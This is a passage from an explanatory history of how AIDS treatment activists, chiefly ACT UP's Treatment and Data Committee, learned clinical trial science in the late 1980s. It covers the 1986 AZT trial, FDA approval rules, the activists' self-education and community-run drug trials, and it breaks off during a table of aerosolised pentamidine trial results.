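# How AIDS activists taught themselves clinical trial science and won scientists' credibility

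## AIDS drug trials when the activists began, 1981 to 1987

AIDS treatment activism was the part of the American AIDS movement that worked on drug testing and approval. Between 1987 and the mid-1990s, a few dozen treatment activists, most with no scientific training, learned enough about clinical trials, statistics and immunology to argue with the researchers who ran AIDS drug trials, and some of their arguments changed the design of those trials. Many belonged to ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), a direct-action group founded in New York in March 1987. Its Treatment and Data Committee studied drugs, trials and regulation. Patient movements for other diseases later followed their example. The case also bears on the newer question of whether people without technical training who campaign about AI safety could learn that field well enough to argue within it, and whether they need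 to.

One of the first trials the activists attacked was the 1986 test of AZT (zidovudine), which became the first approved drug against the AIDS virus. The trial already raised most of the issues they later fought over.

### The disease in 1986

Doctors first recognised AIDS, the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome, in the summer of 1981. Its cause is HIV, a virus that infects CD4 T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. These cells die off over the years. A healthy adult usually has between 500 and 1,500 of them in a cubic millimetre of blood, a measure called the CD4 count. An infected person can feel well for a long time as the count falls, but below about 200 the risk of opportunistic infections rises steeply. These are illnesses that take hold because the immune system has failed, and the deadliest of them in the 1980s was pneumocystis pneumonia. *Predictors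 of the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome developing in a cohort* (1987) followed 1,835 infected men, 59 of whom developed AIDS over a median of 15 months, and found that a low CD4 count was among the predictors of the disease.

*Survival with the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1987) studied 5,833 New Yorkers diagnosed before 1986 and estimated their chance of living one year after diagnosis at 48.8 per cent and five years at 15.2 per cent. Doctors could treat some of the infections that came with AIDS, but until 1987 no approved drug acted on the virus itself.

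### How a drug got approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may be sold. Since 1938 it had required evidence of safety. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress added a demand for proof that a drug works. Edgar and Rothman (1990), in *New Rules for New Drugs*, a history of drug regulation up to the AIDS crisis, point to a second change in the same law. Before 1962 a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected; afterwards it had to wait for the FDA to say yes. They argue that this made the agency cautious. The official who had held up thalidomide received a presidential award, and nobody gave awards for approving a good drug quickly. The FDA also stopped accepting doctors' reports of patients who had improved. It wanted controlled trials, normally in three phases:

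| Phase | What it tests | AZT |
|---|---|---|
| I | Safety and dose, in a small group | 19 patients for six weeks, from July 1985 |
| II | Whether the drug works | 282 patients, from February 1986 |
| III | Whether it still works in a larger trial, often against existing treatment | None before approval |

The whole process typically took six to eight years, and most drugs never reached approval. Treatment Action Group (1995), an organisation of AIDS activists, cited an industry figure of one approval for every five drugs that entered human testing. Suramin, an old remedy for sleeping sickness, had already failed as an AIDS treatment. It blocked the virus in the laboratory, but it gave patients no evident benefit and appeared to cause adrenal failure in several.

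AZT's Phase I results were much better. The virus stopped multiplying in 15 of the 19 patients, their CD4 counts rose and some of them felt better. The researchers still considered this weak evidence of benefit. The trial lasted only six weeks, and people who join a trial often feel and eat better because someone is looking after them, which might itself affect the immune system. Only a comparison could show whether the drug had caused the improvement.

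### The 1986 AZT trial

Burroughs Wellcome, which owned AZT, paid for the drug's Phase II trial and ran it at a dozen medical centres. Margaret Fischl of the University of Miami was one of the lead investigators.

The entry criteria, the rules for who may join a trial, were narrow. Participants needed either AIDS in the form of pneumocystis pneumonia alone, or an advanced case of AIDS-related complex, the name then used for illness from HIV that did not yet meet the definition of AIDS. Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids* reported in September 1986 that the pneumonia also had to be a first bout within the previous four months. Narrow criteria make results easier to interpret, because participants are more alike and have fewer other illnesses, but they also exclude many sick people.

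The researchers first sorted participants by CD4 count, so that neither group would end up with more of the sickest, and then randomly assigned people within each band to AZT or to a placebo, an inactive capsule that looked the same. The 145 people on AZT and the 137 on placebo were all to take a capsule every four hours for 24 weeks. Randomisation matters because doctors left to choose tend, even with the best intentions, to give a new drug to a particular sort of patient, and any later difference between the groups may then come from the patients rather than the drug. Doctors may also see improvement because they expect it, so the trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the doctors treating them knew who had the drug.

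The researchers judged AZT mainly by clinical endpoints, meaning outcomes that matter in themselves, here death and new opportunistic infections. The size of such a trial depends on how sick its participants are, because the evidence comes only from those who die or develop a new infection. The AZT trial could be small because its participants were dying quickly. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a statistically significant result when a drug has a real effect of a given size. Suppose 14 per cent of untreated patients will die during a trial and a drug halves that to 7 per cent. By the usual formula, the trial needs about 300 people in each group for 80 per cent power. With 140 in each, roughly the size of the AZT trial, its power is about 50 per cent. If the participants are healthier and only 2 per cent would die without treatment, a trial of a drug that halves the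 deaths needs some 2,300 people in each group for 80 per cent power. Researchers can use smaller groups only if they run the trial for longer or count something other than deaths.

Equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better, makes it acceptable to leave a dying person's treatment to chance. The National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation*, a study of how AIDS affected drug testing, quotes the classic statement of this condition, which the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave in 1963. Hill said a doctor may accept random assignment only if, in his ignorance, he thinks the choice of treatment "a matter of indifference". The condition is hard to meet because people test drugs they have some hope for. Jonas Salk, sure that his polio vaccine worked, opposed a placebo trial of it as a "fetish of orthodoxy". It is also unclear whose uncertainty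 counts. Fischl and her fellow investigators held that six weeks of data on 19 people had settled nothing. A man with pneumocystis pneumonia could agree with them and still much prefer the drug to the placebo.

Equipoise can also disappear during a trial, so an independent board reviewed the results at intervals while the doctors stayed blind. According to Time, the company and the board had agreed beforehand that if AZT clearly helped patients, everyone on placebo would be offered it at once. The company's project director expected the trial to run until its planned end in December, because it would take "one extraordinary effect" to stop it early.

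The board found one in September. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), the trial's formal report, gives these counts:

| | AZT (145 people) | Placebo (137 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 19 |
| People with opportunistic infections | 24 | 45 |

If AZT had made no difference to survival, the 20 deaths should have been split about evenly between the two groups. If the deaths had been distributed at random among the 282 people, the chance of 19 or more being in the placebo group would have been less than 1 in 100,000. The board concluded that keeping anyone on placebo would be unethical, and the trial ended.

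Because the trial was stopped early, only 27 of the 282 participants had completed the full 24 weeks, leaving it unclear how long the benefit lasted and what the drug did to people who took it for years. Among the AZT patients with AIDS, CD4 counts rose and then fell back to their starting level after 12 weeks. The drug also suppressed the bone marrow, and 24 per cent of those taking it developed severe anaemia and 21 per cent needed transfusions. In January 1987 the FDA's advisory committee voted ten to one for approval. Its chairman, Itzhak Brook, voted against, and his concerns included that healthier people would start taking a toxic drug without evidence. The FDA approved AZT that March without a Phase III trial.

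Both the board and Brook had a point. *Prolonged Zidovudine Therapy in Patients With AIDS and Advanced AIDS-Related Complex* followed 229 of the participants, by then all on AZT. Of those who had taken it from the start, 84.5 per cent were alive at 12 months and 57.6 per cent at 21 months. The 12-month rate was far above the New York figure, though the two groups are not strictly comparable. The virus becomes resistant to AZT taken alone, but the 1986 trial was too short to show this, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment*, a history of the later dispute over early treatment.

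### NIH, NIAID and the ACTG

The FDA judges evidence, and in those years it did not see it as its job to suggest which drugs to test. Public money for research came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a group of federal institutes each with its own field. The National Cancer Institute had done the first work on AZT. But HIV is an infection, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), led by Anthony Fauci, claimed the job of testing AIDS drugs.

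In 1986 NIAID began setting up a network of AIDS Treatment Evaluation Units at university hospitals, with $100 million and a target of 1,000 patients by the new year. In January 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Federal AIDS Effort Lags, Called a ‘Mess’ by Critics* reported 133 patients at 19 units, all of them in two tests of AZT. No trial of any other drug had begun. Fauci blamed part of the delay on AZT's success. He said that once patients with advanced AIDS had an effective drug, no one could ethically give them a placebo, so NIAID had to rewrite its plans to compare each new drug with AZT. Later in 1987 he replaced the units with the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network of university researchers who tested drugs against HIV and the infections and cancers that come with AIDS.

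He hired Daniel Hoth, a cancer specialist from the National Cancer Institute, to run it. Hoth found that many of his new colleagues had to learn the work from the beginning. Cancer doctors had run large joint trials for years because most of their questions needed more patients than any one hospital had. Infectious-disease researchers were used to smaller studies of their own, on which their careers depended. Hoth recalled teaching them how to write a trial plan and deal with the FDA.

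The infectious-disease researchers had also run few studies involving desperately ill people who would take a large risk for a slim chance of gain. Oncologists often enrolled their own patients in trials and had at least been made to think about the awkwardness of doing so. The ethicist Robert Levine called such doctors "double agents", answerable to both the experiment and the patient. Cancer researchers had also sometimes done without a placebo group, comparing treated patients with the records of similar patients from earlier years. The infectious-disease researchers had much less experience of this kind to draw on when AIDS patients began to object to placebos.

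### Patient and research subject

The rules that protected people in medical experiments rested on the assumption that hardly anyone would want to take part. They were a response to scandals. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published 22 examples of researchers who had endangered people without their knowledge. In one, doctors had withheld penicillin from servicemen. A few years later the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which the government's own health service had left hundreds of poor black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the course of the disease. Review boards at every federally funded research centre now had to approve each experiment. The rules, as Edgar and Rothman put it, treated taking part as a burden that society ought to spread fairly and keep away from people who were easily exploited.

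In 1986, no approved drug acted on the AIDS virus, and the surest way for someone with AIDS to get a promising drug was to enter a trial. Edgar and Rothman report the activists' argument that an experimental treatment is a treatment and that people have a right to it. They give the example of a prisoner whose disease has only an experimental therapy. A rule that bars him from trials for his own protection also denies him medical care.

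Researchers answered that a trial is an experiment and that participants should not mistake it for treatment. They were right about a trial's purpose, since half the participants may get a placebo and the drug may fail as suramin did. But the AZT trial placed heavy demands on dying people. It could succeed only if enough of them died, and it restricted concomitant medication (other drugs taken during the trial) that might blur the result. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who helped lead the American Foundation for AIDS Research, told a demonstration in New York that summer that the trial was "an insult to morality". She thought researchers could have compared patients on AZT with the records of earlier patients, as in cancer research. Douglas Richman, an investigator in the trial, later replied that without a placebo group AZT would probably have been thrown out. It had no visible effect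 on opportunistic infections for the first six weeks, or on deaths for even longer, while its side effects were obvious. This is a strong argument for having some comparison, but a weaker one against the comparison Krim proposed. Old records are also flawed, though, because the patients in them may have been less sick or had worse care.

Some trial participants were rumored to be pooling their capsules so that everyone would get at least some AZT. In Miami, participants opened their capsules and tasted the powder, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. Burroughs Wellcome then made the placebo bitter too, and patients in Miami and San Francisco reportedly took their capsules to local laboratories for analysis. The researchers said that blood tests had found AZT in few of the people on placebo, and the size of the final difference between the groups suggests that they were right.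 More widespread sharing would have reduced that difference, so the trial would have had to run longer, with more deaths, before it could show that the drug worked.

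## How the activists taught themselves, 1985 to 1989

Some patients were studying AIDS drugs before ACT UP existed, because they were already taking drugs that nobody had tested. In 1985 Martin Delaney founded Project Inform, a San Francisco group that shared information about treatments. According to his Frontline interview, *Martin Delaney*, he had watched friends treat themselves with black-market medicines. He first meant to collect data on whether the drugs people were buying in Mexico helped or harmed them. John James reached similar readers with AIDS Treatment News, a newsletter he edited and published.

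News travelled fast among these readers because gay communities in the large cities already had their own organisations and press. This made it easier for people with AIDS to find one another than it was for people with heart disease. By October 1987 Project Inform knew of ten buyers' clubs in the United States, groups that sold unapproved drugs to patients and swapped information about them. The director of one in New York, a trained opera singer, said in 1988 that doctors were telephoning ten times a day for advice. The calls are probably better evidence of how little most doctors knew about AIDS than of the director's expertise. Doctors had known of the disease for only seven years, so a layperson who read everything about it could come to know more than a physician who saw the occasional case.

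### A checklist for judging a study

In October 1987 Project Inform's own newsletter, PI Perspectives, told readers how to judge the claims they heard about treatments. It advised them to put little faith in personal testimonials and to look for "objective, measurable indicators". Then came a list of questions to ask about any new drug. The formal report of the 1986 AZT trial had appeared three months earlier, and a reader could have tried the list on it:

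| Project Inform's question | Answer for the 1986 AZT trial |
|---|---|
| What formal research is there? | A Phase II trial with a published report |
| Who did it, and what is their reputation? | Researchers at a dozen medical centres, with the manufacturer paying |
| Where did it appear? | The New England Journal of Medicine, one of four journals that Project Inform recommended |
| Does the report contradict itself or mislead? | The reader has to go through it and see |
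| What controls did the researchers use? | A placebo group, with random assignment and double blinding |
| How many people took part? | 282 |
| Is there a plausible theory of how the drug acts on the virus? | Yes: it interferes with the copying of the virus's genes |
| How did they measure its effect on the virus? | They relied mainly on deaths and new infections instead |

A reader who knows no science can answer about half of these questions from the first page of a paper. The last two are harder. On measurement, Project Inform warned that methods of growing the virus from patients' samples were "notoriously inconsistent", so a reported drop in virus levels might mean little.

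These are the questions a doctor would ask. Project Inform did not suggest that good journals might reject sound work, or that someone without a reputation might have a good idea. The advice was sensible for people who could not repeat an experiment themselves and had to decide whom to trust, but it left them relying on the institutions whose slowness they resented. Project Inform accepted this, and said that it differed from scientists mostly over "the pace of research and the degree of certainty required" before patients could have a drug.

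A good score on the list did not settle whether to take a drug. The AZT trial scores well on nearly every question, but it was too short to show how long the benefit lasted. Suramin would have met the test of a plausible theory because it blocked the virus in the laboratory, but it then failed in patients.

James was moving his readers in the same direction. In 1988 he wrote that people's freedom to use a treatment was important, but that the "more important question is what treatments do in fact work", and how to find out quickly. Anyone could argue about the right to use a treatment, but the activists who took up James's question had to understand clinical trials, which required much more than knowing how to read a paper.

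### Iris Long's study group

In New York the activists began with Iris Long, a chemist who had studied at Hunter College and then worked for eleven years at the Sloan-Kettering cancer institute. In *Iris Long* (2013), a profile in POZ magazine, she largely credited that experience for her AIDS work. Her research at Sloan-Kettering included nucleosides, according to Fight Back's *Iris Long*. These are building blocks of DNA, and chemists can make altered versions that a dividing cancer cell takes up in place of the real ones, so it can't copy its DNA properly. AZT is also an altered nucleoside, so Long had worked on this family of drugs twenty years before it was needed for HIV.

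She later earned a doctorate and held a fellowship in immunology. During the fellowship, she heard a lecturer on skin diseases describe an illness that did not yet have a name. By the mid-1980s she had left paid work and was looking after her sick mother. She wanted to help with treatment research, but drug companies and hospitals did not take volunteers, so she tried the AIDS organisations. She answered the hotline at Gay Men's Health Crisis, a New York support group, and in 1987 she came to ACT UP. She was in her fifties, straight, married and soft-spoken, and had not known any gay people before.

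Jim Eigo was a playwright and fiction writer with no background in science. In the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Jim Eigo* (2004), he recalled walking into an ACT UP meeting by mistake in November 1987 while looking for a legal forum on another floor. In a speech he remembered as something of a jumble, Long asked for people to help her find out which AIDS drugs were on the way and what was holding up their approval. Vito Russo, a film historian, then told the room that it had not shown enough interest, because this work could quickly do the most good for the most people. Only two or three others joined Long and Eigo at the study group's session the next Monday. Russo and the veteran activist Marty Robinson were among them, and they shouted at each other.

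Eigo spent the weeks around Christmas learning how the United States approves a drug, which AIDS drugs existed, and how NIAID's network of hospital units worked. There was not much to learn. AZT was the only approved drug against the virus, a few related drugs were in development, and the government was doing hardly anything about drugs for opportunistic infections. Five of the hospital units were in New York, where the group could visit them. Someone starting ten years later would have had many more drugs and a far larger literature to learn.

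David Kirschenbaum supplied much of the reading. Since July 1987 he had been demanding government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records. His friend David Barr, a lawyer, lent his name to the requests. Boxes of paper arrived every week from NIH and elsewhere, and sympathetic people inside the agencies passed on more. By February 1988 the group was calling itself the Treatment and Data Committee, with "treatment" referring to Long's study group and "data" to Kirschenbaum's files. It was still formally part of ACT UP's Issues Committee but later broke away.

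About five people were doing the work at that point, and they divided it by skill. Long knew the chemistry and had seen how drug companies behave, but in Eigo's recollection she was neither very articulate nor very organised. Eigo could write, do research and organise an argument. Within a few weeks the two of them were drafting one paper after another for ACT UP's general meeting. The group approached researchers before they felt qualified to do so. In February 1988, three months after Eigo's first meeting, four of them talked their way into a meeting with Fred Valentine, who ran the AIDS trials unit at New York University. Afterwards they sent him a written proposal for giving experimental drugs to people too ill to join trials, with a copy to Fauci at NIAID. When Fauci spoke in New York that spring, Eigo attended with a list of questions.

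Long died on 4 April 2026, aged 92. *R.I.P. Iris Long, a Lifesaving HIV Treatment Activist and Ally* (Straube, 2026) points out that she taught when nobody could look things up online and most young activists knew little about how companies develop drugs. Fauci called her the activists' "scientific North Star". In remarks to the New York Times that Gay City News reprinted, he recalled her telling them that anyone who wanted to deal with scientists would "have to understand the science". Peter Staley, a former Wall Street trader who raised much of ACT UP's money, wrote in a tribute carried by POZ that there would have been no Treatment and Data Committee without her.

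Tributes tend to be generous, and Eigo's account does not rule out roles for Russo's intervention and Kirschenbaum's boxes. But it agrees with Staley's on the main point, that Long proposed the work and knew enough to start it. The New York activists were "self-taught" only in that they took no formal course. Long taught them from the first day, and she had spent years working on the class of drugs they most needed to understand. The San Francisco chapter also had professional help, including from Andy Zysman, an emergency physician who joked that his job made other members see him as "a reactionary Republican".

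### Learning backwards from a trial

Mark Harrington became the committee's informal leader. He had studied German critical theory at Harvard and waited tables in a coffeehouse, and he was writing scripts for a film company when he found ACT UP. His only preparation in science was reading his father's copies of Scientific American as a boy. He thought this had kept him from finding science intimidating, as many people do.

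Harrington started by staying up one night to write down all the scientific and federal bureaucratic terms he would have to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary, which ACT UP distributed to members. With it, a newcomer could read a trial plan or a journal article to the end.

Activists often learned the science in the opposite order from biology students, who normally begin with cells and molecules and reach drug trials years later, if at all. The San Francisco activist G'dali Braverman called the activists' approach "ass-backwards". They began with the protocol, the written plan, of a particular trial that patients had been asked to join. From there they worked back to how the drug acted, then to the biology of the virus and the immune system. They also learned about the companies, agencies and advisory committees that decided what happened to the drug.

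Even the 1986 AZT trial, which was simple by later standards, required a reader to learn several kinds of science. To understand why participants took a capsule every four hours, a reader needs to know how quickly the body clears the drug and how the drug works. HIV carries its genes as RNA, and an enzyme called reverse transcriptase has to copy them into DNA before the virus can take over a cell. AZT resembles one of the four building blocks of DNA. When the enzyme adds AZT to the growing chain, the next block has nothing to attach to and the copying stops. AZT also interferes with dividing cells in the bone marrow, which have to make DNA, and this helps to explain the anaemia seen in the trial. The researchers sorted participants by CD4 count, so a reader needs to know what CD4 cells do and why losing them leads to pneumonia. They enrolled 282 people for 24 weeks, and a reader needs some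 statistics to judge whether that was enough.

Someone who learns science by studying a particular trial is answering questions they already have, and can immediately use what they learn to argue about that trial. But their knowledge has gaps, so they can know a great deal about AZT and related drugs and very little about the parts of immunology that no current trial involves.

Learning the science was also hard at first. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, remembered that her first meeting of the local chapter's Treatment Issues Committee was so full of acronyms that she thought, "Oh, they're speaking Greek". A member named Hank Wilson told her to read a stack of papers, about a foot high, on granulocyte macrophage colony-stimulating factor. This protein prompts the bone marrow to make white blood cells, so it interested people whose marrow AZT had damaged. Lein did not understand a word.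 After reading the stack about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own lingo, like surfing, and "not that complicated if you sit through it".

Repetition works here partly because medical papers are so alike. Nearly all describe the patients, the treatment, the measurements and the results in that order, and they use the same few dozen terms. A reader who has worked out one paper on a subject will find the next much easier. Rereading helps less when a paper depends on mathematics it does not explain, and the activists needed someone to ask about that.

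The activists also learned by questioning scientists at meetings. A few hundred ACT UP members went to the Fifth International Conference on AIDS in Montreal in June 1989. The protests there got the attention, but members interested in treatment spent the eight days attending talks and questioning the speakers. Eigo's favourite picture of himself from those years shows him from behind, projected on a huge screen above a scientist he is grilling about ddI, a relative of AZT. Activists also gave formal poster presentations, including one on the FDA's handling of ganciclovir, a drug for an eye infection that blinded many people with AIDS.

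Activists also prepared for particular people by reading their work. Early in 1989 they testified before a committee that was reviewing the approval of cancer and AIDS drugs, chaired by Louis Lasagna, an authority on clinical trials. He said afterwards that the New York group "must have read everything I ever wrote" and had quoted whatever suited it. The reading was selective, but lawyers prepare to question expert witnesses in the same way, and it takes much less time than learning a whole field.

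### The level they reached

By the end of the decade, the leading activists could talk with researchers about technical topics in statistics, immunology and virology, such as Kaplan-Meier curves, cytokine regulation and resistance mutations.

A Kaplan-Meier curve estimates how many people survive over time when researchers have followed some people for longer than others. Suppose ten people enter a trial. One dies in the second month, so nine tenths have survived. In the third month another moves away, alive. In the fifth month one of the remaining eight dies, so seven eighths of those still under observation survive that month. The estimated chance of living past the fifth month is 9/10 × 7/8, or about 79 per cent. Each time someone dies, researchers multiply the previous estimate by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of people who die at that time and *n* is the number they were still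 following just before. The person who moved away counts only until leaving. Leaving that person out would give 7 survivors out of 9, or 78 per cent, and assuming that the person lived would give 8 out of 10.

The three answers are close in so small an example, but they can differ widely when many people have short follow-up. Many people in the AZT trial had short follow-up because it stopped before most participants had finished. Anyone arguing about its results needed to know that the right-hand end of such a curve may be based on very few people.

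Cytokines are proteins that immune cells use to signal one another, and Lein's foot-high stack was about one of them. Knowing about them helps a reader follow a claim that a drug will restore part of the immune system without acting on the virus. HIV also constantly makes copying errors, and some of these, called resistance mutations, make the virus less vulnerable to a drug. In someone taking AZT alone, resistant copies keep multiplying while the others do not, and they eventually become the majority. A reader who knows this will ask whether the benefit seen in any short trial would last.

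A university student could learn all of this in the first years of a degree, without a laboratory. It is enough to follow a conference talk and find a weak point in a trial's design, but not to do the research. Fight Back, which reconstructs an ACT UP meeting from March 1989, describes many on the committee as knowing as much about AIDS medicine as career scientists and doctors. Eigo claimed less for himself, telling the ACT UP Oral History Project that his expertise "was never in the science of it". He had studied the complicated drug approval process and the rivalries between branches of the government, quickly and well.

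This second kind of knowledge was probably as useful as the first, and the researchers had less of a lead in it. The activists were studying trial plans and FDA procedures at about the time Hoth was teaching the same subjects to the ACTG's infectious-disease specialists. A virologist knew far more virology than Eigo but might not know which office had delayed a drug, or why.

### Teaching the rest of ACT UP

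The committee could do little without the several hundred people who came to ACT UP's Monday meetings, and those people would not risk arrest over something they did not understand. So the committee had to teach as well as learn. Eigo thought ACT UP had taught its members to explain things by forcing them to be concrete and to reduce everything to a few points.

The best-known result is the FDA Action Handbook of 1988, which Eigo and Harrington wrote with others to prepare members for that October's demonstration at the FDA. Its 35 pages began with the question "What Is the FDA?", then covered a short history of the agency and the standard steps of drug approval. Next came a section of "Drug Horror Stories" and one on the people whom trials left out, among them women, people of color, drug users, prisoners and children. Like a good introductory lesson, the handbook explained the normal procedure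 before the cases in which it goes wrong. ACT UP also held teach-ins. United in Anger's *Unit 4*, a study guide to a history of ACT UP, lists both the handbook and a Treatment and Data teach-in document as resources. The organisation's Media Committee then condensed the handbook further, into a few demands that a reporter could grasp.

The handbook taught members how the approval system worked, but it was also propaganda by people who wanted that system changed. Eigo and Harrington wrote in it that of all the agencies that had neglected AIDS, only the FDA was "actively blocking the delivery of promising drugs". The horror stories supported this charge, whereas one about suramin, which may have harmed patients who took it, would have supported the FDA's caution. At the demonstration, ACT UP demanded immediate access to any drug that had come through Phase I as safe and, in theory, effective.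 AZT's Phase I trial had included 19 patients and lasted six weeks.

Most of the teaching was more routine. Fight Back gives Long a part in the committee's report to the meeting of 13 March 1989, on aerosolized pentamidine, an inhaled drug that prevents pneumocystis pneumonia. She was to tell members that the drug was cheap, that doctors had known for years how well it worked, and that a placebo trial was no longer possible because nobody could ethically withhold it. She was also to say that New York's Medicaid programme would now pay for it although the FDA had not approved it, and to advise members to ask a doctor about it and tell other people. Listeners who had never heard the word equipoise would have understood why it mattered, and those with low CD4 counts would have known what to ask for.

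The committee's other teaching project was a list of trials. People with AIDS in New York who wanted to join a trial could not easily find out which were open or who could enter. POZ's *All in Good Time*, a chronology of AIDS activism, records that ACT UP proposed a registry of AIDS trials to the Presidential Commission on the HIV epidemic in February 1988. The witness list in *Research Hearing* (1988) shows how close the different teachers had become by then, since it puts Herb Spiers, the chairman of ACT UP's Issues Committee, on the same panel as Delaney and James, under the heading of underground drugs and information networks.

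The activists built the registry themselves rather than wait for the government to do it. They set it up as the AIDS Treatment Registry, a separate organisation that United in Anger describes as a spin-off of the committee. Listing a trial usefully requires getting its entry criteria and putting them into plain words, so the work taught the people who did it about trial design as well as serving patients. It also took the committee's teacher, Long, away from the committee, because by early 1989 the registry was taking up all of her time.

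By then others could carry on the work. In June, nineteen months after Long's appeal for volunteers, the committee's members arrived in Montreal with ACT UP/New York's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), which proposed new models for clinical trials and set out research priorities.

### Who they were and how much time they gave

The activists who learned the most were new to science, but most were used to studying. Eigo called them "displaced intellectuals from other fields". He had a graduate education in theatre, had published fiction, and had for years written several letters a week for Amnesty International on behalf of political prisoners. Harrington was a writer and Barr a lawyer. All of them were used to reading difficult texts and arguing in front of people who might disagree, skills they could use long before they knew any immunology.

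ACT UP as a whole was unusually well educated too. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz surveyed 413 of its New York members for his dissertation, *The sociology of AIDS activism, the case of ACT UP/New York, 1987-1992* (1992). Eighty per cent were men and 78 per cent were white, and most were gay and between 26 and 35 years old. Thirty-five per cent, or about 145 people, had done at least some postgraduate study. More than half had been to demonstrations before they joined. The survey covered the whole organisation and does not give the make-up of the Treatment and Data Committee, but it shows that the committee had an exceptional pool from which to recruit people who could teach themselves from journal articles. The members also differed greatly from many of the people then getting AIDS, a large number of whom were poor, black or Latino, or had caught the virus from shared needles.

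Most of the members in Elbaz's sample did not have HIV, but Eigo, who was himself uninfected, said that many at the core of the committee did. Those members were studying drugs they expected to need. At the worst point, about five ACT UP members were dying each month. Eigo once said that he associated each AIDS illness he could describe with a particular face, "every one the face of a friend".

The committee grew from Long's small group to as many as sixty people at a weekly meeting, some of whom never went to ACT UP's general meetings. Most were not experts and did not try to become experts. Accounts of how members learned come almost entirely from the few who succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted those who took home a foot-high stack of paper and did not come back.

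Those who stayed gave the work a great deal of their time. Eigo said that for four years AIDS work was almost all he did, and that all his writing went into papers on drugs and trials. To his surprise, some of the papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Few people can live like that, but Long had left paid work before she joined, and a former professor paid Eigo's rent in the years when he had no job.

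## Trials that patients and their doctors ran themselves, 1985 to 1990

Some patients and doctors were running their own AIDS drug trials before the Treatment and Data Committee was named. They worked through ordinary medical practices instead of university hospitals. A doctor who already saw dozens of people with AIDS could hand out a drug, watch for side effects and record the results during visits the patients would have made anyway. John James argued in AIDS Treatment News that such trials would start sooner than NIAID's and cost far less. The trials had to be simple because few doctors' offices could do elaborate laboratory tests.

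In San Francisco, doctors led the trials. Donald Abrams and other physicians connected with the University of California and San Francisco General Hospital formed the County Community Consortium in 1985, at first to share news about treatments with practising doctors. Some of those doctors became interested in research, and the consortium began to organise trials, much as the National Cancer Institute already did with community cancer doctors. Abrams thought the arrangement made follow-up easier, since a patient who dropped out of the study would still see the same doctor. People often leave a trial because they are doing badly, and if researchers lose track of them, the drug looks better than it is.

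New York's Community Research Initiative, sponsored by the People With AIDS Coalition, opened in May 1987. Patients helped choose and design its trials. Its administrator, Thomas Hannan, and one of its board members, Michael Callen, both had AIDS. Its medical director was Callen's doctor, Joseph Sonnabend, a microbiologist with a practice in Greenwich Village. By February 1988, 80 private doctors were taking part and the initiative had approved five trials, according to the Presidential Commission on the Human Immunodeficiency Virus Epidemic's *Research Hearings* (1988).

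People with AIDS also sat on the board that reviewed the ethics of each trial, alongside seven doctors and two law professors. They got some blood tests removed from trial plans as too burdensome. When DuPont proposed a trial of the drug Ampligen that excluded women and drug users, the board approved it only on condition that DuPont enlarge the trial to include both, and DuPont agreed. The group also resisted placebos in any trial whose participants might die before it ended, and it let everyone in its trials take something to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia. Sonnabend told the commissioners that this last rule would make trials of other drugs harder to design, because the pneumonia could no longer serve as an endpoint.

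Burton Lee, a cancer doctor on the commission, objected to enrolling the drug users. He said that no cancer trial anywhere accepted people who were still injecting, because they and their data were too unreliable. Carol Levine, an ethicist on the group's review board, replied that a trial could fairly require people to keep to its schedule, but that the investigator should decide case by case who could do so. Another commissioner suggested reporting the results both with and without the drug users. That would work in a large trial, but the Ampligen trial was to have 50 participants, too few to divide.

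Hannan told Lee that he was not a scientist and that running the science properly was not his job. The group was already looking for someone who knew FDA regulations to replace him.

### Aerosolised pentamidine

Both groups tested pentamidine, an old drug that doctors injected to treat pneumocystis pneumonia. Injections could damage the kidneys, among other side effects. When patients inhaled the drug as a fine mist, it went directly into the lungs and much less of it reached the rest of the body, so they might be able to take it for years to prevent the disease. Prevention was urgent for people who had already had the pneumonia. Sonnabend later wrote in POZ that at least 60 per cent of them had it again within a year.

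In February 1987 the researchers in NIAID's new network ranked a trial of inhaled pentamidine as a high priority. They then spent more than a year writing and rewriting the plan and negotiating with LyphoMed, the drug's manufacturer, and did not begin recruiting patients until June 1988.

Callen and other activists met Fauci in May 1987 and asked him to recommend preventive treatment for people at high risk. Fauci refused because he had no data showing that it worked. Callen went back to New York and told his fellow board members, "We're going to have to test it ourselves."

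Accounts differ on which drug the request to Fauci concerned. Some say it was pentamidine. Sean Strub, an AIDS activist and writer, insisted in HuffPost that it was Bactrim, a cheap antibiotic pill, and Fauci's reply, which Strub quotes, also refers to Bactrim. Fauci said that he had no authority to issue guidelines and had offered to help researchers design a trial. A 1977 study had already shown that Bactrim prevented the pneumonia in children with leukaemia. This was good evidence that it worked against the infection, but people with AIDS had bad reactions to it more often than other patients, and nobody had tested how well they would tolerate it. Sonnabend prescribed it anyway. By Callen's count, 16,929 Americans died of the pneumonia between that meeting and February 1989. Strub thinks most of them might have lived if Fauci had spoken up. Sonnabend, who was just as angry about the delay,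 wrote that prevention would have extended lives rather than saved them, because doctors still had no effective treatment for HIV.

The San Francisco consortium asked NIAID to pay for a pentamidine trial and was turned down, so it took money from LyphoMed and the University of California. The trial began in July 1987, eleven months before NIAID started recruiting for its own. The doctors randomly assigned 408 people at 12 centres to one of three doses, and nobody received a placebo. The CDC's *Guidelines for Prophylaxis Against Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia*, which the federal Centers for Disease Control published in June 1989, give the results after an average of ten months:

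| Dose | Total over four weeks | People | Cases of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg every two weeks | 60 mg | 135 | 33 (24%) |
| 150 mg every two weeks | 300 mg | 134 | 25 (19%) |
| 300 mg every four weeks | 300 mg | 139 | 18 (13%) |

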